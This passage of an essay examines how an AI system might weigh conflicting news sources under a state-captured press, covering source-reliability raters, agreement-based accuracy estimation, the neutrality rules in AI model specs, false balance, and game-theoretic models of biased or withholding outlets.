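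The FTC dropped its demand for records on April 16, 2026, saying that its settlements with WPP and two other agencies had made them unnecessary. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had broadened a campaign of retaliation against it, and accused the FTC of trying to stop it from selling to advertising agencies. A federal judge refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued because, according to a lawyer for NewsGuard, the company had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported that a panel of judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer in early October about what harm the FTC had caused. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

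These orders bind advertising agencies, and an AI company can still license NewsGuard's scores. But the orders treat any opinion on whether news is true as a political viewpoint, and if that is right, nobody can produce a non-political accuracy rating. The case also shows that a government can pressure a rater much as it can pressure a newspaper. NewsGuard told the FTC that complying with the demand had cost it more than 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. If many assistants relied on a few raters, influencing those raters would be an easy way to influence what the assistants tell people.

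In its petition to the FTC, NewsGuard (2026) disputes that its ratings are biased against the right, saying that many left-leaning outlets score below comparable right-leaning ones. FIRE adds that some of the conservative sites asking the government to act have lower scores than their conservative competitors. This is evidence that NewsGuard doesn't simply mark down conservatives, but a smaller bias could still exist. Comparing average scores for the left and the right wouldn't settle the question, because a gap could come from a biased rater or from a real difference in accuracy. The ratings were meant to measure accuracy, so we would need a separate measure to tell these apart.

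One possible measure of reliability is public trust. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting Misinformation on Social Media Using Crowdsourced Judgments of News Source Quality*, asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. When they gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the average ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. But people also tended to distrust sites they had never heard of, so this measure could favor state television in a country with a captured press, where it may well be the most familiar outlet.

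### When a grade changes

The State Media Monitor graded the US Agency for Global Media, the federal agency that runs Voice of America, as independent every year from 2022 to 2024. In 2025 it moved the agency to State Controlled, the lowest of its seven grades.

The June 2026 edition of State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* gives four reasons for the change. President Trump ordered the agency's dismantling in March 2025, his administration installed political allies as its leaders and froze grants to affiliated broadcasters, and the agency put large numbers of staff on leave. These reasons concern governance, money and staffing, and don't by themselves show that anyone dictated a story.

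By October 2026, State Media Monitor was putting more weight on reported interference in Voice of America's editorial decisions, which its profile now cites alongside funding cuts as a basis for the 2026 grade. In January, NPR reported that an executive had urged editors on the Persian service not to book guests who might criticise Trump. In March, four of the broadcaster's journalists sued, alleging that managers had suppressed coverage and made them publish White House talking points almost word for word. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case. The NPR report and the lawsuit make the low grade more convincing, but both appeared after the Monitor had assigned it.

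The October profile also limits the grade to the federal broadcasters. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia, separate non-profits that USAGM funds, now need their own assessments.

Small changes like these have large effects when grades are used to label data. Li and colleagues reduced the Monitor's seven grades to two, controlled and independent, and applied the 2025 grades to English web pages collected since 2013. A Voice of America article from 2015 therefore counts as controlled because of what happened to the agency in 2025. They labelled 58.3% of the 15.7 million pages from American state and public media as controlled. Under the Monitor's 2024 grades, the figure would have been zero. The new grades thus changed the category of about nine million pages whose text had not changed, including pages from Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia.

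Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and test how much it matters. In their English data, the controlled share of state-media pages rises from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025 with the 2025 grades, and from 33% to 82% with the 2022 grades. The overall trend is upward with both sets of grades, but an assistant that used the labels to decide whether to believe a single article, such as one about Iran in 2015, would be badly misled.

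The simplest fix is to date every grade and match it to the article's date. A developer would also need to follow the rater's corrections. For example, State Media Monitor left the broadcaster PBS out of its 2025 data, then reconsidered, and its *United States of America (USA)* (2026) lists PBS as Independent Public.

### Estimating reliability from agreement alone

Statisticians have a way to estimate accuracy without anyone deciding what is true. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked it out for doctors who had assessed the same patients when nobody had a record of the right assessments. In outline, it works like this:

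1. Take the most common answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate how often each observer errs, measured against those guesses.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to observers who seem to err less.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method estimates a separate error rate for each possible true answer. This would be useful for assessing partisan outlets, because State Television may be very accurate when the police are innocent but very unreliable when they are guilty.

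For three sources and yes-or-no claims, a short formula shows why this can work. Suppose that half of the claims are true, that each source is equally accurate on true and false claims, and that the sources make their errors independently. For each source, let

*a* = 2 × accuracy − 1,

so that *a* is 1 for a source that is always right and 0 for one that guesses. Score a source +1 each time it is right and −1 each time it is wrong, and its average score is *a*. Now score each pair of sources +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, and call the average *c*. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the pair's score on a claim is the product of their two individual scores. Because their errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

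*c*₁₂ = *a*₁ × *a*₂, *c*₁₃ = *a*₁ × *a*₃, *c*₂₃ = *a*₂ × *a*₃.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels *a*₂ and *a*₃, which leaves

*a*₁ = √(*c*₁₂ × *c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃).

Suppose the true accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which makes the *a*'s 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Sources 1 and 2 will agree on 74% of claims, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The *c*'s are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Someone who knew only these agreements could calculate that *a*₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so source 1 has an accuracy of 0.9. The same calculation gives exactly 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two. (With a limited number of claims, the estimates would be rougher.)

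The method gives two possible answers, because a square root can be positive or negative. Three sources with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree with each other exactly as often as these three do, so the method has to assume that the sources are right more often than wrong. That assumption is usually safe for doctors, but less safe for outlets reporting on a government that owns them.

Hwang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to assistants in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*. Their system puts a set of questions to each source separately and, without knowing the right answers, estimates each source's reliability by comparing its answers with those of the others. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves passages from a few sources that are both reliable and relevant, then weights their votes by reliability. This improves on a simple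 majority when some sources are careless or dishonest independently of one another. It answers the objection that a rater needs a standard to judge sources against, as long as the sources' errors are independent.

### What happens when outlets copy each other

Partisan outlets often make the same errors for the same reason. Suppose source 1 still has an accuracy of 0.9 and source 2 an accuracy of 0.8, but source 3 now copies everything from source 2. Sources 2 and 3 always agree, so *c*₂₃ = 1. Source 1 agrees with each of them equally often, so *c*₁₂ and *c*₁₃ are both 0.48. The formula then gives

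*a*₁ = √(0.48 × 0.48 / 1) = 0.48,

which is an accuracy of 0.74. For each of the two copies it gives *a* = 1, or perfect accuracy. The best source now has the worst rating. An assistant that used these ratings would ignore it completely, because no amount of evidence can outweigh a source that is never wrong.

Even partial copying can do damage. The next table assumes that sources 2 and 3 both have an accuracy of 0.8 and that source 3 copies source 2 on only some claims.

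| Share of claims copied | Estimated accuracy of source 1 (truly 0.9) | Estimated accuracy of sources 2 and 3 (truly 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 19% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0.74 | 1.00 |

When source 3 copies about one claim in five, all three sources look equally reliable, and when it copies more than that, the ranking puts them in the wrong order. Two newspapers could easily share that many claims by reprinting the same news agency or, as Lai found for American coverage of foreign leaders, by following the same official briefings.

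This matters most where one owner holds most of the outlets. If the owner sets a common line, the outlets agree because of it, and the method treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. It also rates the independent outlet lower as the owner's line gets less accurate. Suppose the owner's outlets are right on only 60% of political claims, and the independent outlet is still right on 90%. Then *c*₁₂ and *c*₁₃ are both 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The formula rates the independent outlet at 0.58, barely better than guessing, and the owner's outlets at 1.0. Owners could therefore raise their outlets' ratings by having them repeat one another.

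With three sources, we can't detect this from the agreements, because some set of three accuracies will fit them unless the formula produces an accuracy above 1. A fourth source allows a check. If all four make independent errors, then *c*₁₂ × *c*₃₄ must equal *c*₁₄ × *c*₂₃, since both are the product of all four *a*'s. Suppose source 4 is independent with an accuracy of 0.7, while source 3 copies source 2 on everything. The first product is 0.48 × 0.24, or about 0.12, and the second is 0.32 × 1 = 0.32. The mismatch shows that some sources are not independent, and the perfect agreement between 2 and 3 suggests which ones.

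An assistant could then count the two copies as one source, and do the same for outlets that share an owner. The State Media Monitor's grades would be more useful for this than for ranking outlets, because they help show which outlets answer to the same government. But they would not cover every case. Montesinos kept his contracts with Peru's television channels secret, so someone who checked who owned the channels would have counted several independent sources.

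Merging dependent sources can leave too few. In the square, the two state outlets become one source, and so do the two opposition outlets if they follow the same party line. That leaves one agreement rate from which to estimate two accuracies. If the two sides agree on 74% of claims, their accuracies could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 1.0 and 0.74, and either side could be the more accurate one. If they disagree more often than they agree, which is likely on political claims, at least one of them must be right less than half the time, but the agreement rate isn't enough to tell which. The method needs at least three independent sources, and a country with two political camps may not have a third.

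### Agreement across camps

Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to attach corrections to posts, takes a different approach to the problem of copies. Volunteers write notes and other volunteers rate them as helpful or not. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Wojcik and colleagues (2022) describe the formula in *Birdwatch*, named after an earlier version of the system. It predicts each rating as

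rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is a baseline and *i*ᵤ measures how generous the rater is. The product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is large when the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint, and the standard rule publishes a note only if *i*ₙ exceeds about 0.40. The system infers the viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without labels for who belongs to which camp.

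Suppose there are 90 raters in one camp, with *f*ᵤ = 1, and ten in the other, with *f*ᵤ = −1. Let *μ* be 0.3, ignore differences in generosity, and count a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. All 90 members of the larger camp like note A, but only two of the ten in the smaller camp do. Note B appeals to 80% of each camp. Note A has more support overall, with 92 helpful ratings to note B's 80. But the formula explains note A's ratings with *f*ₙ = 0.4 and *i*ₙ = 0.3, so it stays hidden. Note B has *f*ₙ = 0 and *i*ₙ = 0.5, so it appears. (The real system also penalises large values, which changes the numbers slightly.)

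A developer could adapt this to news by treating outlets as the raters and claims as the notes. An owner with nine outlets would then gain little by opening a tenth, since it would have the same viewpoint as the others. This is an advantage over the accuracy formula, which rewards the owner for every copy.

But the formula often gives no answer. On the claim that the police fired first, the opposition outlets would give a 1 and the state outlets a 0, which makes *i*ₙ equal to 0.2. The claim that the crowd fired first would also get 0.2, with the camps reversed, so neither claim would pass. Most notes on X never reach the threshold either. That is tolerable when the only consequence is a missing note, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know who fired first.

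Opposing camps can also agree on something false. A government and its opposition may both want to hide a bribe that members of both parties took. And if the government has driven one camp's outlets out of business, the system can only look for agreement among those that are left. These might be split mainly between two factions of the ruling party, and a claim that both factions accept would pass easily.

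An assistant could still rank the outlets by testing them on the claims that both camps accept. For example, it could check which outlets correctly reported election results that both camps later accepted. But the two camps are most likely to agree on subjects where neither gains much by lying, so an outlet could do well on this test and still be unreliable about the shooting.

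## The view that every side should be reported without a verdict

An assistant can tell the user what each camp claims even when it can't rank one above the other. On the every-side view, it should do only that and give no verdict. "State Television reports that gunmen in the crowd opened fire" is true whoever fired, and a user can check it in a minute on the broadcaster's website. If the assistant instead said that the crowd fired first, it might be wrong, and it would then repeat the mistake to everyone who asked.

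The other main argument is that an assistant serves people in every camp. Government and opposition supporters will both ask about the square, and if the assistant sides with one group, the other has a reason to switch to an assistant that agrees with it. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) calls forming opinions a core part of human autonomy and says an assistant's goal is to assist humanity, "not to shape it". It lists selective emphasis, omitting viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics as possible ways of steering a user. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator and a civil servant, who all serve people across political divides. The comparison to a judge fits this view poorly, however, because judges give a verdict after hearing both sides.

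### Rules for neutral assistants

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the edition released on October 29, 2026 as a reorganisation around five values. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) writes in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not guess which one a user would like. A user whose earlier chats favoured the opposition should therefore get the same account of the square as anyone else. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with an older one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

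OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for the square because many users will ask something like "Why did the police open fire on the marchers?", which assumes that they did.

Under the 2025 edition, the model should present the strongest arguments for each position but avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. OpenAI's examples of questions with more than one valid position include whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, and affirmative action. People can agree on all the facts about these and still disagree. For factual questions, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, but this is little help with a question such as who fired first.

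OpenAI also lets developers override the default by instructing a model to answer from one political viewpoint, and acknowledges that the user may not know. State Television could offer its viewers such a chatbot, although some kinds of intentional deception would break OpenAI's usage policies.

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states the aim that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction". A news report, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, lists some behaviours the company tries to prevent: expressing personal political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language, and covering only one side of a contested topic. The report objects that OpenAI never defines bias. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that uses paired prompts to request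 the same kind of help from two opposing political positions. The test grades whether the responses are equally thorough, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses.

A July 2025 US executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order did not include a numerical test of balance.

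A model can pass a test of even-handedness without getting the facts right. A test using paired prompts might request one speech blaming the police and another blaming the demonstrators. Two equally good speeches would get full marks regardless of which side had fired first.

### Scoring an answer against conflicting documents

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how an answer treats documents that contradict each other. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and, for each claim, labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. This produces two scores, and lower is better for both. The first is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. The second is the share of relevant documents that contradict a claim, averaged over all the claims.

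Suppose an assistant has the four reports on the square and answers "The police fired first". Two documents support this and two contradict it, so the scores are 1 and 0.5. The answer "Opposition outlets blame the police, and state outlets blame the crowd" should score 0 on both, because Liu and colleagues count a document as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim. The method therefore rewards attribution, as supporters of the every-side view would want.

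This score also rewards siding with the majority. If the government opened six more channels, eight documents would support "The crowd fired first" and two would contradict it, so that claim would average 0.2 and "The police fired first" would average 0.8. Training a model to lower the score would teach it to take the side with more outlets whenever it takes a side.

Telling a model to be balanced may not achieve much. Liu and colleagues tested three fairly small models on 100 questions with conflicting search results. With an ordinary prompt, 51% to 54% of the models' claims were in conflict. Prompts that asked for balance lowered that share by less than two percentage points, and a "super-balanced" version raised the share from 54% to 56% for one model, Qwen3-32B. These gains are too small for a developer to rely on, although Liu and colleagues describe the prompts as helpful.

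### Worsnip's argument for reading every side

There is also a case for consulting every side that doesn't depend on the user's autonomy. The philosopher Alex Worsnip, in *The Obligation to Diversify One’s Sources*, argues that people have a duty to follow news from across the political spectrum, even if one side is right about politics. In outline, his argument is:

1. Every outlet has to choose what to cover, and it can't avoid using its values to decide what is important. That alone is not bias.
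2. It is bias when an outlet plays down a story because the story is inconvenient for its political position. This is so even if the position is correct.
3. Outlets on all sides do this to some degree.
4. Someone who reads only one side therefore gets a skewed picture, even if every report is true.
5. Readers can't correct for this by discounting what they read, because they don't know how much is missing.

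For the third step, Worsnip cites a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty both processed evidence about deterrence in a biased way. He also gives examples from British newspapers. Left-leaning ones put the pound's crash after the Brexit vote on their front pages, but mostly left its later recovery to the business section. He admits that each example could be disputed. The argument requires some bias on every side, but not equal amounts.

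A simple calculation shows how much selection can matter. Suppose six independent clues suggest the police fired first and four suggest the crowd did, and each clue doubles the odds in the direction it points. A user who starts at even odds and sees all ten reaches odds of 2⁶ / 2⁴ = 4 to 1, or 80%, that the police fired first. State Television reports only the four clues that suit the government, and Opposition TV reports only the six that suit the opposition.

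| What the user sees | Clues against the police | Clues against the crowd | Probability that the police fired first |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Television only | 0 | 4 | 6% |
| Opposition TV only | 6 | 0 | 98% |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 80% |
| Both, after the government has suppressed four clues | 2 | 4 | 20% |

Neither outlet reports anything false in any of these cases. Watching both gives the user the right estimate, which neither outlet gives alone. But if the government has kept four of the clues from reaching Opposition TV, a user who watches both ends up at 20% when the full evidence supports 80%. (This assumes that the user treats the clues they see as all there are. Someone who knew about the suppression would discount the result, but might not know by how much.)

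An example that Worsnip adapts from the philosopher Roger White fits a captured press well. A guest at a party full of economics professors asks several of them about interest rates, and all of them expect a rise. The guest then learns that someone at the door asked every professor the same question and shot those who didn't expect a rise. Worsnip uses this to show that evidence loses force once we know how someone has filtered it. Questioning more professors at the party wouldn't help the guest, just as quoting more of the outlets that a government has allowed to survive wouldn't help an assistant.

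The chapter *Echo Chambers, Fake News, and Social Epistemology* disputes that relying on one source is the problem. It argues that the problem with Donald Trump's watching only Fox News and similar sources was that they were unreliable. This objection is good where a reliable outlet exists, since adding worse ones could make a reader less accurate. Worsnip partly agrees, because he allows readers to skip a source they have good reason to think is factually unreliable. But even an accurate outlet can leave out facts that don't suit it, and a reader will often discover this only by comparing it with another outlet.

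Worsnip's argument supports consulting every side, but not withholding a verdict. The duty he describes applies to gathering evidence, so an assistant could fulfil it by reading all four outlets and still tell the user which account is more likely. He also rejects the idea that news media should report competing views without judging between them.

### False balance

Climate coverage is the standard example of balance that misleads. In *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled 636 articles from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Maxwell Boykoff later found that American newspapers had moved closer to the scientific consensus by 2005–2006. Worsnip cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues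 that this kind of balance gives readers a false impression of how strong the evidence is.

Critics could identify the imbalance because climate scientists had assessed the evidence independently of the newspapers. Nobody has independently assessed the evidence about the square, so giving the two accounts equal space might be about right or badly wrong.

Worsnip adds that if the media stay neutral on anything disputed, people can suppress the truth simply by denying it. Suppose a demonstrator's phone video shows a police officer firing into a quiet crowd, and State Television calls it a fake without giving a reason. An assistant that reports the video and the denial as two equal claims lets the government cancel out strong evidence without offering any of its own.

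Someone also has to decide what counts as a side. The four outlets make the shooting look like a dispute between the government and an opposition party. Shopkeepers on the square, families of the dead and police officers who refused to shoot may disagree with both, but none of them owns a television station. An assistant can't include everyone, and Worsnip points out that choosing who to include involves judging which views are reasonable. He says the media often choose based on who has power, which is hard to defend.

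### Can better balance fix this?

People often reply that balance should be proportionate to the evidence. OpenAI asks for this, and Anthropic's constitution says that even-handedness does not justify false balance. This deals with the climate case. But an assistant has to weigh the evidence to decide each side's share, so its answer already contains a verdict. If it gives the opposition's account four paragraphs and the government's one line, the user can guess what it concluded but not why. It would be better to state the conclusion and the reasons.

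OpenAI's rule is also based partly on how widely people accept a view, but wide acceptance is a poor guide where the government controls the press. Most people in the country might accept State Television's account because they have heard no other, and the assistant would then give that account more space.

Clear attribution is easier to defend because it doesn't require the assistant to know who is right. But it has to tell the user more than the outlet's name, since Yemen, for example, has two news agencies called SABA. It also has to cover the choice of facts, not just the disputed claims, because Lai and colleagues found that answers drawn from left, center and right articles still inherit slanted facts.

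An assistant can also state which side is missing. OpenAI's approved answer about Tiananmen Square describes the 1989 massacre and adds that China excludes it from newspapers, textbooks and the internet. OpenAI's honesty rules support doing this more widely, because they define lying by omission as withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding. Information about who controls an outlet would often meet that definition. But search results contain only what somebody published, so the assistant needs to know from elsewhere whose account might be missing.

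### Two answers about the square

An assistant that aimed only for balance might answer the question of whether the police fired first like this:

> State Television and the State News Agency report that gunmen in the crowd opened fire and that the police shot back. Opposition TV and an opposition news site report that the police fired on peaceful marchers. Several demonstrators and one police officer died.

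Now suppose that the assistant has also looked into who controls the outlets and what their coverage lacks. It could write:

> It is not clear who fired first. State Television and the State News Agency, both government-controlled, report that gunmen in the crowd opened fire. Opposition TV and a news site owned by the largest opposition party report that the police fired on peaceful marchers. Outlets on the same side may be repeating one account, so this is closer to two sources than four. Several demonstrators and one police officer died. State Television has not shown any gun taken from a demonstrator, and the opposition outlets have not explained how the officer died. None of the four has quoted doctors, shopkeepers on the square or the families of the dead. No foreign reporter was there.

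A user who reads the balanced answer learns that there is a dispute, who is on each side, and that people died. They may well conclude that the evidence is evenly split, because two outlets contradict two others. A user who doesn't know the country may also mistake the State News Agency for a neutral wire service.

The longer answer doesn't establish who fired first either, but it gives the user reasons to put little weight on the number of outlets. It also lists further evidence to look for, such as a doctor's account of the wounds or proof that the police had seized a gun. A user who reads a new report the next day can then judge whether it adds anything or repeats one side's story.

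Adding this information creates a new way to slant the answer. If the assistant mentioned the missing gun but not the officer's unexplained death, it would lean towards the opposition without writing anything false. One safeguard is to check whether each side has shown the evidence it would gladly have shown if its account were true. The assistant also has to be accurate about how far it searched. If it has read only one short passage from each outlet, it can tell the user that those passages quote no doctors, but not that the outlets never did.

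## The view that each report should be judged by its outlet's interests

Suppose that a day after the shooting in the square, State Television reports that a police officer fired the first shot. On the interests view, an assistant should tell the user that the police very probably fired first, because State Television would hardly ever report that if it were false. An assistant that gave every side without a verdict would just add the report to its list of claims.

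An admission against interest is a statement that hurts the side its source serves. On the interests view, an assistant should give these statements a lot of weight and give little to statements that help an outlet's own side. This doesn't require any outlet to be neutral or even honest, as long as the assistant has a fair idea of what each one would have reported if the police had fired first and what it would have reported if they hadn't. Triangulation means using this knowledge about several outlets with different biases to infer what happened.

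### Accusations, denials and admissions

As in the earlier calculation, the user starts at even odds, and Opposition TV's accusation (probability 0.9 if the police fired first and 0.6 if they did not) has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. This time State Television is a little more candid, and would concede that the police fired first with probability 0.2 if they did and 0.01 if they did not. A concession has a likelihood ratio of 20, and a denial has a ratio of 0.80 / 0.99, or about 0.81.

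| What the user has seen | Odds that the police fired first | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition TV's accusation | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| The accusation and State Television's denial | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| The accusation and State Television's admission | 30 to 1 | 97% |

State Television is very dishonest in this example, since it hides the truth 80% of the time when the police are guilty. Its admission of police guilt is still strong evidence, because it would almost never make one by mistake. Likewise, if Opposition TV reported that a demonstrator had fired first, a user should take that much more seriously than the same claim from State Television.

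The drawback is that admissions are rare. After hearing the accusation, the user should expect State Television to concede only about 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.01). The other 88% of the time, the user is left with a 55% probability that the accusation is true, which is close to even odds.

### Why copied reports add nothing

Suppose five opposition outlets report that the police fired first, but four of them copied Opposition TV. Each copy has a ratio of 1, because it would appear whether or not the story was true, so the probability stays at 60% until State Television responds.

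An assistant that mistook the five reports for independent ones would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and get 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%. After a denial from State Television, its estimate would still be 86%, when the right figure is 55%.

Real cases often fall between full copying and full independence. If each of the other four outlets copies Opposition TV half of the time and does its own reporting otherwise, the probability that it makes the same report is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if the police fired first and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 if they did not. Each extra report then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.19 instead of 1.5, and all five reports together bring the user's probability that the police fired first to 75%.

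Identical phrases, the same unnamed witness or the same misspelt street name are good signs of copying, since independent reporters rarely make the same mistake. But outlets that follow the same party line can be dependent without showing any of these signs.

### When a biased source is more useful than a neutral one

*The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) models a rational decision maker who gets imperfect advice. Under some reasonable conditions, the decision maker should choose advice biased towards what they already favour, even when that advice is no easier to get. This challenges the usual assumption that a neutral adviser is better than a biased one.

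The reason is easiest to see with a user who doubts the accusation against the police and gives it only a 20% chance. This user will blame the police only if the probability rises above 50%. (The numbers are invented, not Calvert's.)

- A neutral outlet that is right 70% of the time reports that the police fired first. The ratio is 0.7 / 0.3, which brings the user to 37%, so they don't change their mind.
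- Opposition TV's accusation brings them to only 27%.
- State Television's admission brings them to 83%, and they change their mind.

Only State Television can change this user's conclusion. Without a source, the user would be right 80% of the time, and the neutral outlet doesn't improve on that. Relying on State Television raises it to 83.2%, because the user learns the truth in a fifth of the cases where the police are guilty and is misled in only 1% of the cases where they are innocent. A neutral outlet that was right 90% of the time would be better still, but this country has none.

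Myers (1998) applied Calvert's idea to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. If a leader's most hawkish adviser opposes a war, the leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser could not give.

### Sources that can hide facts but cannot invent them

When evidence is hard to fake, an outlet's main choice is whether to show it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts when the parties can withhold information but can't lie. They found that a sophisticated reader who knows the subject and what each party wants may not need competition. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed reader, but readers need less knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

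A sophisticated reader can manage with a single source by assuming the worst about anything it withholds. Suppose everyone knows that State Television had a camera on the square. If it aired only footage that was at least fairly good for the police, viewers would assume that any unaired footage was bad. The station would then want to air mediocre footage too, so that viewers wouldn't think it was bad. By the same reasoning, the station would air everything except the very worst footage, and if it withheld that, viewers would correctly infer how bad it was.

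This breaks down if the station might not have any footage. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a formula for what a reader should believe after silence. In a simple case, the user starts at 50% that the crowd fired first, and any footage is equally likely to justify any belief from 0 to 100%. The station has footage with probability *p* and hides it if it would justify a belief below some cut-off *c*. At the cut-off, airing the footage and hiding it leave the user with the same belief, so

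*c* = [(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × *c* × *c*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *c*].

The top line averages two possibilities. Either the station has nothing, which leaves the user at 50%, or it is hiding something that would leave the user at *c*/2 on average. If *p* is 50%, *c* is 41%, so silence lowers the user's belief in the government's story only from 50% to 41%. Silence lowers it to 24% if *p* is 90%, and to zero if *p* is 100%. An assistant could therefore learn a lot by finding out that State Television's camera was on the square, even if the station never aired its footage.

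The same reasoning applies to weak attacks. If State Television has spent a month looking for damaging stories about an opposition leader and can report only an unpaid parking fine, a viewer may reasonably think better of the leader. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) found that negative information about a candidate can strengthen support even in a model where voters are rational.

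Adding an opposed outlet doesn't always bring out more evidence. Kartik and colleagues prove that if showing and hiding evidence are both free, a source in their model hides exactly as much as it would if it were the only one. A second source makes the first reveal more if hiding evidence is costly, but less if showing it is costly. The reader can be worse off with two opposed sources than with one.

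To see why, suppose that Opposition TV has a video that hurts the police but would risk a lawsuit by airing it. If it were the only outlet, it might take the risk, because viewers would otherwise think too well of the police. If a second outlet is also reporting on the square, Opposition TV can expect that outlet's reports to move viewers towards the truth on average, so it has less to gain from airing the video. When concealment is the risky choice, a second outlet has the opposite effect and makes the station more likely to air the video. Kartik and colleagues illustrate the risk of concealment with Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury.

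In a country with a captured press, opposition outlets probably face the greater risk in publishing, since the government can sue or raid them. State outlets have little to fear from hiding things unless the government falls. This makes it unwise to rely on competition between outlets to bring out the facts.

### Advisers who can lie

Verbal claims are easier to fake than footage. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies two advisers who both know the truth and can say anything they like. They advise a decision maker in turn, and the second adviser hears what the first says.

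Suppose the number of people who died in the square could be anything from 0 to 100. State Television wants the user to believe a number lower than the truth, and Opposition TV wants the user to believe one 10 higher than the truth. State Television reports first. The user believes its number unless Opposition TV then reports one at least 20 higher, in which case the user believes Opposition TV.

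If 40 people died, State Television does best to report 40:

- If it reports 40, Opposition TV could push the user to 60. But it wants the user to believe 50, and 60 is no closer to that than 40, so it goes along with 40.
- If it reports 35, Opposition TV prefers to push the user to 55, which is much worse for State Television than 40.
- If it reports 30, Opposition TV can answer with 50, exactly the number it wants.

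The user learns the exact toll even though both outlets want to mislead them. The method works only for tolls below 80, because above that Opposition TV can't credibly threaten to report a toll 20 higher.

A second adviser biased in the same direction doesn't help. If both wanted a higher number, the first could exaggerate slightly and count on the second to go along. Krishna and Morgan give an example where one adviser wants a number 2.5 too high (on this scale) and the other wants one about 11 too high. A user who asks only the less biased adviser is typically off by about 9. When both advisers influence the answer, the typical error rises to about 16 even in the best outcome they find, so the user should ignore the more biased adviser. This is another reason not to be impressed by a long list of outlets from one camp, even when they aren't copying each other.

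Opposed advisers also fail if both are extremists, meaning that each prefers the most extreme answer on its side whatever the truth is. The user then learns nothing from either. This is a serious problem for the question of who fired first, because it has only two answers and each camp prefers its own whatever happened.

If State Television cared only about what viewers believed about the shooting, its words alone would be worthless as evidence. The 20% chance of an admission must come from something else, such as a journalist who insisted on reporting what they saw, or the station's fear that somebody's phone video would expose a denial. An assistant that sees an admission should look for what may have prompted it, because the reason affects how much to trust the admission.

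### Readers who want slant

An outlet may also slant the news because its audience likes it that way. In Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, readers dislike two things: slant, and news that conflicts with what they believe. A newspaper serving readers who all believe *b* will then turn the data *d* into a report somewhere between the two:

report = *w* × *b* + (1 − *w*) × *d*,

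where *w* is larger when readers care more about having their beliefs confirmed. If 10 people died, readers expect 2, and *w* is one half, the newspaper will report 6.

Competition doesn't fix this. If a second newspaper opens and all readers still expect 2, both newspapers report 6 and only the price falls. Two private newspapers with no ties to each other or the government can therefore report the same wrong number. Mullainathan and Shleifer expect this on subjects where a country's readers mostly think alike, such as a disliked foreign country or the prosecution of an unpopular group.

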